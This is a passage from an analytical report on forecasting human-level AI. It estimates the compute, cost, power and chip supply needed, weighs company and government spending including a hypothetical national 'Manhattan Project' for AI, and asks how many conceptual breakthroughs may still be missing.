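|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 50-fold | 20-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10-fold | 100-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3-fold | 330-fold | 6.9-fold |

An outsider who guessed 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have estimated the familiar threefold rate, but using the true compute figure could raise the estimate to sixfold or more.

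This reasoning works only for forecasters who measured total effective compute from performance. Others calculate it by multiplying a guess at training compute by an assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If their guess was five times too high, they must either reduce their estimate of present effective compute fivefold or raise the assumed rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold reduction equals about eight months of growth. The reduction delays forecasts that target a fixed amount of compute, such as one of Cotra's anchors, but makes little difference to forecasts that extend a trend in time horizons or coding uplift from its present level.

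Training efficiency may differ widely between companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the startup Magic reports a still larger gap. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, with about 50 times less compute. The run took around half the FLOP of GPT-3's pretraining and cost about $500,000. A later run, ten times larger, produced a model that predicted text better than any publicly available open base model. Estimates based on published models could therefore be years behind the best private methods.

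Efficient training at these sizes is also evidence against the strongest interpretation of the scale experiments, that methods improve mainly because runs grow. But Kaplan's ceiling does not show how fast Anthropic's runs grew, and McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. The size of the final run is also a poor measure of how many chips a developer has, because a leading developer has many more than a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies. It can use the others to test ideas, generate training data and serve customers, or to train a much larger model with its existing methods.

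## Converting compute into money, chips and electricity

To turn a compute requirement into a budget, a forecaster needs to know how fast chips work in practice and what an hour on one costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip could perform each second if it were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

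### A run of 10^28 FLOP

Take a training run of 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, the run takes:

10^28 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 billion chip-hours

A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, would need 2.9 million H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost $14 billion. Denain and Wu assume prices between $1.50 and $3, which would put the cost at $10–21 billion.

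Besides the chips, the electricity has to power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2024 OpenAI's data centres had 0.6 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and computing power equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. That is 1.5 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the example needs 4.3 GW, about the output of four large nuclear reactors.

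Newer chips need less electricity for the same computation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and a rack of 72 draws roughly 130 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build. Epoch AI spreads this cost over the life of the equipment, adds running costs, and gets $8.5 billion a year for a centre full of Blackwell racks, or about $1.75 per chip-hour.

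| 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation | H100, rented | Blackwell, owned |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Chips | 2.9 million | 1.2 million |
| Power, including cooling | 4.3 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Cost of the run | $14 billion | $5 billion |

The $5 billion pays for 100 days' use of a cluster that would cost about $80 billion to build, and someone must raise that $80 billion first. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* similarly estimates that a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP around 2028 would cost about $6 billion on a $60 billion cluster. The annual cost also depends on how soon the chips become obsolete. A 1 GW centre costs $13 billion a year if its chips last three years and $7 billion a year if they last seven.

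Utilisation of 40% is optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and at most 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating attempts. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute. If half of the 10^28 FLOP ran at 40% and half at 10%, the H100 run would take 17 billion chip-hours and cost $35 billion. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would reduce both figures, because it doubles the chip's peak speed.

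At the same prices, the requirements from earlier methods differ widely in cost. Kokotajlo's settings for coding uplift imply about 60 times the effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, which would cost $3–8 billion if it all came from more chips and none from better methods. Cotra's median for a brain-sized network trained on medium-length tasks was 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, that run would now cost $20–60 trillion, more than any company or government could afford. If they have improved sixfold a year, it would cost $300–900 billion, which some could afford.

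### Everything besides the final run

Before the final run that produces a released model, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. When two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts in order to sell shares, Denain and Wu found that final runs took a minority of R&D compute there too, although both companies spent far less than OpenAI.

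The next table puts these estimates beside Epoch AI's breakdown of company costs. The periods differ, but all fall in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Final runs, as a share of R&D compute | R&D compute, as a share of all costs | Serving users | Staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | – | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 59% | 3% | 38% |

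Multiplying the first two columns gives the final runs' share of all costs, which was about 10% at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai. Combining OpenAI's first figure with Anthropic's second suggests about 4% for a leading American developer. A forecaster who budgets only for the final run would therefore understate the company's total costs by a factor of 10 to 25. A company that spends $5 billion on its final run would then have total costs of $50–125 billion, part of which its customers would pay.

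Anthropic's real share may be lower still, because Epoch AI used projections that a news outlet had obtained in December 2025. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Costs were therefore about $12.7 billion instead of the projected $9.7 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that, close to the projection, so most of the excess was in staff and other costs.

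These ratios could change if a developer put far more of its chips into one model. OpenAI did the opposite in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

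### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarises the company's filing for its share sale. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

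Both companies rent nearly all their chips, so most of the construction spending appears in other companies' accounts. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026 (*AI's compute wars*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry invests nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Demand has still outrun supply. Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on compute rented at short notice and at higher prices, and its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

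At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would have taken all of them for 170 days. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Either company could then finish the run in 100 days with less than half its capacity, if it were willing to take those chips away from customers and research. So if human-level AI needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, one company could supply the compute without any further growth in the industry, but it would have to commit an unusually large share of its chips to a single run.

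### Whether investors will keep paying

Fourfold growth soon requires much more money than the developers earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed one large project. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans for $50 billion of American data centres. Lenders have since committed almost the full amount.

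Most of the money is for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of these systems. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers further losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest group of lenders with this protection charges 5.75% interest, while unprotected lenders, who are also repaid last, charge 8.5%. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Together, the loans come to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for a typical data centre.

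Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case for this is good over the next year or two, since investors accepted some unprotected exposure to Anthropic even before its revenue took off, but it is weaker for the growth that later forecasts require. The guarantors profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt Broadcom's business just when its guarantees came due. The big cloud companies also have less spare cash than they did. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

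Anthropic's obligations have grown quickly. Sacra reports $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with about $448 billion due before 2031 and $70 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Against these, the company had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public about 800 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise roughly $56–63 billion, or enough for a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate.

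So far revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI did worse in 2025, with revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But by August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

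A forecast of human-level AI in 2028 can rely largely on data centres that companies have already ordered, but a forecast of 2032 that assumes several more years of fourfold growth depends on investors providing money that nobody has yet promised.

### Power, memory and chip factories

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. It accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost of a 1 GW data centre, under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage. Paying twice as much for power would therefore raise the total by only about 7%. Getting enough power to one site in time is harder, because power stations, transformers and grid connections take years to build.

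80,000 Hours estimates that even if AI chip sales stay at their current level, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that share to at least 40%. The US could build enough power stations for that, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might delay them.

Suppose, more modestly, that power companies around the world could supply AI data centres with an extra 375 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 43 GW. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about cooling and usage, that would support roughly 50 GW of additional computing equipment. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need a little over 20 GW if they were as efficient as OpenAI's. AI's power capacity would then somewhat more than triple in five years, whereas OpenAI's tripled in 2024 and again in 2025.

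Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because chips improve. According to Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. That implies about 40% more computation per watt each year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the extra electricity in the example would allow the world's AI compute to grow about 1.8-fold a year until 2030, compared with threefold in 2025.

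If they succeed, two plans could take up more than half of the 50 GW by the end of 2028, even allowing for some overlap. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. Few countries could host such growth. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW is about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

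An earlier Epoch AI study found that a single training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts its requirements at 5 GW, chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, and hundreds of billions of dollars. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, and with the same 100 days and 40% utilisation as before, the run would need about 64 GW. Running for 300 days would cut this to a third, and 8-bit arithmetic would halve it again, so the chips would need to be only about twice as efficient as OpenAI's were in 2025 to reach 5 GW.

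Memory is now in short supply too. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside its processor, and a manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two. According to Epoch AI, memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory matters especially for serving users, because a model has to keep fetching its parameters from memory as it writes each token. FLOP counts can therefore mislead a forecaster estimating how many AI workers the world could run. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

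Chip factories may impose the firmest limit. Until recently, chipmakers could shift capacity from phone chips to AI chips, so AI chip production grew much faster than chip production as a whole. 80,000 Hours reports that AI now uses around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. After one more doubling, AI would use nearly all of that capacity, and further growth would depend on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, the compute available for AI would grow a little over 50% a year.

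### Growth after 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry partly by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to others. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

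The industry cannot keep quadrupling its compute every year for long. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, quadrupling compute requires spending to roughly triple. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, over $9 trillion in 2029 and nearly $30 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the world's output. Investors could not provide this much unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

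*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its median scenario, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and investment then grows only 20% a year for lack of power and chips. Epoch AI initially had spending rise faster, but lowered the growth rate because all the training runs it implied would have used an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. The cluster costs $30 billion in the low scenario and $1 trillion in the high one. The low scenario already looks doubtful, since Anthropic's lenders have committed more than $30 billion for one order of chips, though for several sites. OpenAI's plans also include a slowdown. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company projects $121 billion in compute spending by 2028, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year after 2026.

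Slower growth delays a forecast more when its target is further away. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and 2.5-fold a year after that, with 1.5-fold coming from growth in compute and 1.7-fold from better methods.

| Effective compute needed, as a multiple of December 2026 | Date if tenfold growth continues | Date if growth slows after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | end of 2028 | end of 2028 |
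| 10,000 | end of 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 1 million | end of 2032 | mid-2037 |
| 100 million | end of 2034 | mid-2042 |

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute human-level AI requires might give each order of magnitude a 10% chance of being the one that is enough. The chance of human-level AI arriving would then be 10% in each year of fast growth, but only 4% in each year afterwards. If 2030 passes without human-level AI, moving the forecast back by one year for every year that passes would wrongly assume that progress was continuing at its old speed.

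80,000 Hours makes this argument and adds that the supply of researchers will also run short in the early 2030s. If growth in both compute and staff slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of all other outcomes.

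The slowdown is not certain. TSMC spent only $150 billion on new factories and equipment over five years, a sixth of Anthropic's present commitments. If AI earned trillions of dollars, it could pay for much faster expansion, though this would still take years. AI could prevent the slowdown sooner by improving its own methods on existing chips, which Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts. If it can't do so by the early 2030s, progress will probably slow. This may be one reason Lifland put his 90th percentile for an Automated Coder as late as 2070.

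## Estimating the scale of concentrated effort

The companies that buy most of the world's AI chips compete with one another and use many of those chips to serve customers. A government could instead put money, chips and researchers into one programme to build human-level AI. Whether this would make human-level AI arrive sooner depends on whether more money can speed up the remaining work, and on how much the programme would add to what companies already spend.

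### When money can buy progress

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) define the "runway" as the period when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and defined the remaining problems well enough for a huge engineering project to solve them within a few years. They argue that in 1932 the US could have devoted 40% of its output to military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody could yet have listed the tasks to spend the money on, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives.

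They describe a problem as having a large surface area if many people can usefully work on different parts of it at once. They give no formula, but Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate how much extra processors speed up a program, gives a rough idea:

years needed = s + (T − s) ÷ n

T is the number of years the work would take with present resources, s is the number of those years taken up by steps that must be done in sequence, and n is the factor by which resources increase. Levin and Maas have in mind a project that shortens a wait of ten years or more to about three and a half, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in the Apollo programme. A tenfold increase in resources would cut ten years to three and a half only if s were 2.8 years or less. If s were eight years, the same increase would save less than two years, and another tenfold increase would save about nine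 more weeks.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI research had most likely not reached the runway, because basic discoveries were still missing. They also considered it possible that the field had already reached it without most people noticing, if adding parameters, data and compute to models like GPT-3 would be enough. A third possibility was that there might never be a runway, because research would continue at its usual pace until one inexpensive discovery made existing systems generally intelligent. In that case, a giant project would not have helped much at any point. They thought this would be surprising, since large-scale engineering had completed all the most comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project. But they chose those examples because they were large projects, so the sample leaves out discoveries that needed no such effort.

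Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the runway is near. The last column of this table is a rough assessment for late 2026.

| Sign | What would suggest a runway | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | No agreed list |
| Production function | A known relation between resources and results | Good for prediction error, poor for the ability to do a job |
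| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare discoveries | Largely true of recent progress in programming |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways round each likely obstacle | Many developers, most of them using similar methods |
| Fast feedback | Researchers can test ideas quickly | Fast for programs and proofs, slow for work that takes months |
| Behaviour of insiders | Companies or governments suddenly commit far more money | True of companies, not of governments |

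They relied heavily on insiders' behaviour to judge that the runway was still ahead. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have funded more. By the same reasoning, today's spending is evidence that the field has reached the runway. It is weaker evidence than the same spending would have been in 2020, because AI companies now have paying customers, and investors may expect good returns from systems well short of human level.

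### Manhattan, Apollo and company spending

To estimate how much a government might spend, Levin and Maas looked at the share of the economy the US devoted to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated that each peaked at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). In 2020 that share was about $80 billion a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put it at $122 billion, and growth and inflation have since raised it to roughly $130 billion.

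Levin and Maas thought such a project would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Six years later, four companies each plan to invest more than that in a single year. The figures for the first five companies below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Some of these figures are the top of a range.

| Spending in 2026 | Amount | As a multiple of 0.4% of US GDP |
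|---|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet, capital spending | $205 billion | 1.6 |
| Microsoft, capital spending | $170 billion | 1.3 |
| Meta, capital spending | $145 billion | 1.1 |
| SpaceX, including xAI, capital spending | $88 billion | 0.7 |
| All five | $828 billion | 6.4 |
| OpenAI, compute | $50 billion | 0.4 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI research, because some of the capital spending pays for warehouses and rockets, and much of the rest pays for chips that serve customers. No single AI developer spends 0.4% of GDP on research. Even so, private companies now have access to the money that Levin and Maas expected only a few governments to find, though spending it has strained their finances. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than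 their operations brought in.

Levin and Maas also gave a relative definition, under which a Manhattan-scale effort has 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. In 2020 the two definitions roughly agreed. Now, 10 to 100 times OpenAI's compute budget would be $500 billion to $5 trillion a year, or about 1.5–15% of US GDP. The US has spent a share near the top of that range on its entire military only during major wars. A programme at 0.4% of GDP would be large by historical standards, but no longer a large increase over existing projects.

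The estimate also depends on how past spending is converted into today's money. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $34 billion after adjusting for inflation, so McCarthy's "0.3 of the Manhattan Project" would be about $10 billion. Adjusting for the size of the economy instead makes both figures about ten times larger. Early budgets for such projects are also a poor guide to their final cost. According to Stine, the original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, a fifteenth of what it cost.

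### Two programmes that started too early

Governments have twice paid for large programmes that aimed at something like general machine intelligence. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, which Muehlhauser describes as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its planners wanted machines that could reason, converse in ordinary language and translate. They chose to build computers with many processors that drew logical conclusions from stored facts and rules. The government spent roughly $400 million on the project. The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but fast logical inference did not lead to general intelligence, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the government offered the project's software to anyone for free.

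The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $100 million a year. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and plan, and chose three military applications to demonstrate these abilities: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme helped to advance speech recognition and parallel computing. Its vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions, but DARPA lost interest in it before the end of the decade. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly believed it was on the "runway", the stage at which a concentrated effort could greatly shorten the time needed to reach the goal.

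Neither programme tested what a Manhattan-scale effort could have done. Each cost about 0.002% of its country's GDP a year, 1/200 of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. In 1985, 0.4% of US GDP was about $17 billion, enough to buy around 1,000 Cray-2 supercomputers if the manufacturer could have built them. At their combined peak speed of 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, they would have needed about 160,000 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so no plausible government budget could have produced today's language models.

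The same machines could have performed the roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, in about three days, so a well-directed programme might have brought that result forward by many years. But the programme would also have needed a million labelled photographs, and DARPA had no way of knowing which method would work. Levin and Maas's runway depends mainly on how well researchers understand the problem. In the 1980s, a programme aimed at human-level AI would have lacked both the understanding and the hardware.

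Governments could make the same mistake again. Levin and Maas accept that nine out of ten attempts might be premature, but argue that the tenth would still matter. If that many are premature, the announcement of a national project would be only weak evidence that human-level AI is close.

### What pooled American chips could train

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run the US could support if the government combined private companies' AI resources and spending reached the level of the Manhattan or Apollo years. They used 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, because they counted everything that NASA spent at its peak and not only Apollo. If 80% of three years' money buys chips, and each dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year, the total speed is:

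0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s

These chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic doubling their speed. Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than they expected that scale without a national project.

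A training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 2,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It would also use more than 30 times what Kokotajlo's settings for coding uplift require, even with no improvement in methods. Whether it would be enough to train Cotra's brain-sized network on medium-length tasks depends on algorithmic progress. If methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to the end of 2027, the run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods, well short of the 3 × 10^34 required, but it would be enough if they improve sixfold a year.

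The electricity estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), less than the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that power companies planned to install in 2027. They seem to have assumed that chips running at 40% of their peak speed use 40% of their full power. But chips also draw a lot of power while they wait for data, and without that reduction the estimate would be about 18 GW. The government could use emergency powers to take electricity from other users, as Berg and Ho suggest, but supplying 18 GW to one place by the end of 2027 would be much harder. Developers might have to spread the run over several sites.

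A war over Taiwan could prompt a national project to build human-level AI, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips. Developers normally test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large training run. Those tests have to happen one after another, so they are part of the serial fraction, s, in Amdahl's law, and more chips do little to shorten them.

Since 2025, company investment has grown so much that the government's money would matter less than its power to pool resources. An extra $130 billion a year would add about 16% to what the five companies in the table invest. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 16% increase is less than six weeks' growth. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing chips, with no extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is about a year's growth. If better methods raise effective compute tenfold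 a year, the gain from pooling is closer to eight months' growth.

Even this gain may be hard to use. OpenAI and Anthropic could each train a much larger model on the chips they already have, but they presumably think the chips are better used for experiments and paying customers. A national project could ignore customers but would still need to run experiments.

### Proposals, and the programme that exists

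In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that around 2026 or 2027 people throughout Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

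Most of the arguments for such a project are about security more than speed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and companies that would start with a pilot and gradually absorb the other projects. He thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country.

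Others doubt that a government takeover will happen. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. One reader replied that those industries had no choke point like uranium enrichment, whereas AI depends on enormous training clusters that a government could control.

The programme that the US has funded is much smaller and has a different aim. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, as an Energy Department effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion, partly in compute and access to models. Even if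 they spent all of this in one year, it would be less than 6% of a Manhattan-scale budget.

Congress has been reluctant to provide more. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027, less than Amazon invests in a day. Some of the money may not be new. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting funds from other research when Zhang asked him about them.

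According to Stine's comparison, the US spent more on energy research from 1974 to 2008 ($118 billion in 2008 dollars) than on Apollo ($98 billion), with less success. Apollo had one clear goal and one customer, the government, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. The Genesis Mission supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), so it resembles the energy programme more closely. A project aimed at human-level AI would have a clearer goal, but its managers would first have to agree on what "human-level" means.

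### Shared results, secrecy and independent approaches

A single project could pool research results as well as chips. Developers now keep their best methods secret and repeat one another's experiments. If the 50-fold reduction in compute that Magic reports also holds at larger scales, sharing the best methods could help more than pooling hardware. The leading American companies would gain less from sharing if their methods are already similar.

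A project that shared its work internally would probably be more secretive towards outsiders. Congressional leaders approved effectively unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about the work. An equally secret AI project would lose the help of outside researchers, who have found important mistakes. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With one project and no publications, the old rule might have stayed in use longer.

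The value of independent teams depends on how much their approaches differ. If five teams each have a 20% chance of finding a necessary idea, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five follow the same plan, that chance may be little more than 20%, and merging the teams loses almost nothing. A single project can also pursue several approaches. The Manhattan Project produced both enriched uranium and plutonium because its managers were unsure which would work. Pursuing several approaches costs more than pursuing one, and managers under pressure to finish quickly may choose one too soon.

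In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite of a secret national project. Governments would delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The aim is to avoid disaster and a dangerous concentration of power.

A national project could also provoke a rival. Levin and Maas argue that once governments believe money can buy AGI, each will reason that the others can do the same, and will start early even if the science is uncertain. A forecaster who expects one national project should therefore allow for a second. Two projects would compete for the same limited supply of advanced chips, so together they might bring human-level AI forward by much less than their budgets suggest.

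## Estimating how many conceptual breakthroughs are missing

A large budget can bring human-level AI sooner only if researchers already have the ideas they need. If they don't, the date depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are new ideas that more computation and engineering can't replace. A forecaster then has to estimate how many breakthroughs are missing and how often they happen, and both estimates depend on what counts as a breakthrough.

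### What counts as a breakthrough

Most researchers would count the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, as a conceptual breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that equals about two and a half years of growth. Developers might have reached the same performance later with the older LSTM design, which would mean the transformer saved time but was not strictly necessary, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to test this.

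Learning from human feedback is harder to classify. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But GPT-3 already had most of the relevant knowledge, so one could also call the method a good finishing step.

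Training models to reason at length combines two older ideas. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and by 2022 they knew that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how well the two worked together.

A forecaster might count one breakthrough since 2017 under a strict standard or three under a generous one. A catalogue by Peter Barnett, discussed below, lists 36 innovations from roughly a decade. Any of these standards will do if the forecaster applies it to both past and future breakthroughs. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs three more ideas as important as the transformer cannot assume they will arrive as often as the innovations in Barnett's catalogue did.

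### Asking experts for a number

Demis Hassabis has estimated the number of missing breakthroughs at least twice. In 2018, he called deep learning one component of AI and said he expected to need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). By January 2026, he thought "one or two more" might be enough (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He added that scaling up existing ideas might be enough without them, but he leaned towards thinking they would be needed.

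Taken literally, these statements mean that between four and 11 breakthroughs arrived in a little over seven years, or one every eight to 22 months. At that pace, the last one or two would take between eight and 44 months. But Hassabis may also have decided that some of the ideas on his earlier list were unnecessary, which would have lowered the count without any new breakthroughs.

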